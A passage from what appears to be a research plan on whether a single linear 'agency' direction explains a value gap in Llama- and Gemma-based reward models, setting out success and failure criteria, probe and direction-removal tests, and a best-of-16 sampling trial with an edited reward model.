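| User's stated priorities | The two accuracies converge and their average holds | The average falls towards 50% |
| Mathematics and code | The loss is no larger than with the matched random direction | The loss is clearly larger |
| Pleasantness and quality | Removing these directions leaves most of the value gap | Removing one of them closes the gap equally well |
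| Undisputed "best" and "worst" pairs | Accuracy holds under both framings | Accuracy falls under either |

The single-word test is the most demanding. An edit fitted to paragraphs of advice need not change how a model ranks "freedom" and "love", so success would be good evidence that one axis underlies the model's scoring of both advice and single words. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the leaning on single words might not extend to full answers. Testing the unedited models on the advice questions would settle this, because they would show little or no value gap there if the leaning did not extend.

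Other mixed results would also be informative. If a single direction for agency failed but separate directions for freedom and achievement worked, the values would still be linear, but agency would not be a single axis. If a probe could detect agency on every topic but removing its direction did not change the gap, the model would represent agency without using that direction to score answers. If the edit worked in the Llama-based model but not in the Gemma-based one, the value gap would have no single linear explanation.

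Training largely closed the gap in some of the other released models but not in others, which allows a further check. If agency is as easy to read in the first group as in the second, training changed how the model uses the value but left its representation in place, which would favour editing the reward head. If agency is harder to read in the first group, training changed the layers below the head, and editing the head alone may miss part of the cause.

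An edit that passed all this would still need a trial under optimisation. The trial that takes the least compute is best-of-16 sampling on the held-out dilemmas, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. Training a language model on the edited scores would take more compute, and Nadaf lists it as an open question.
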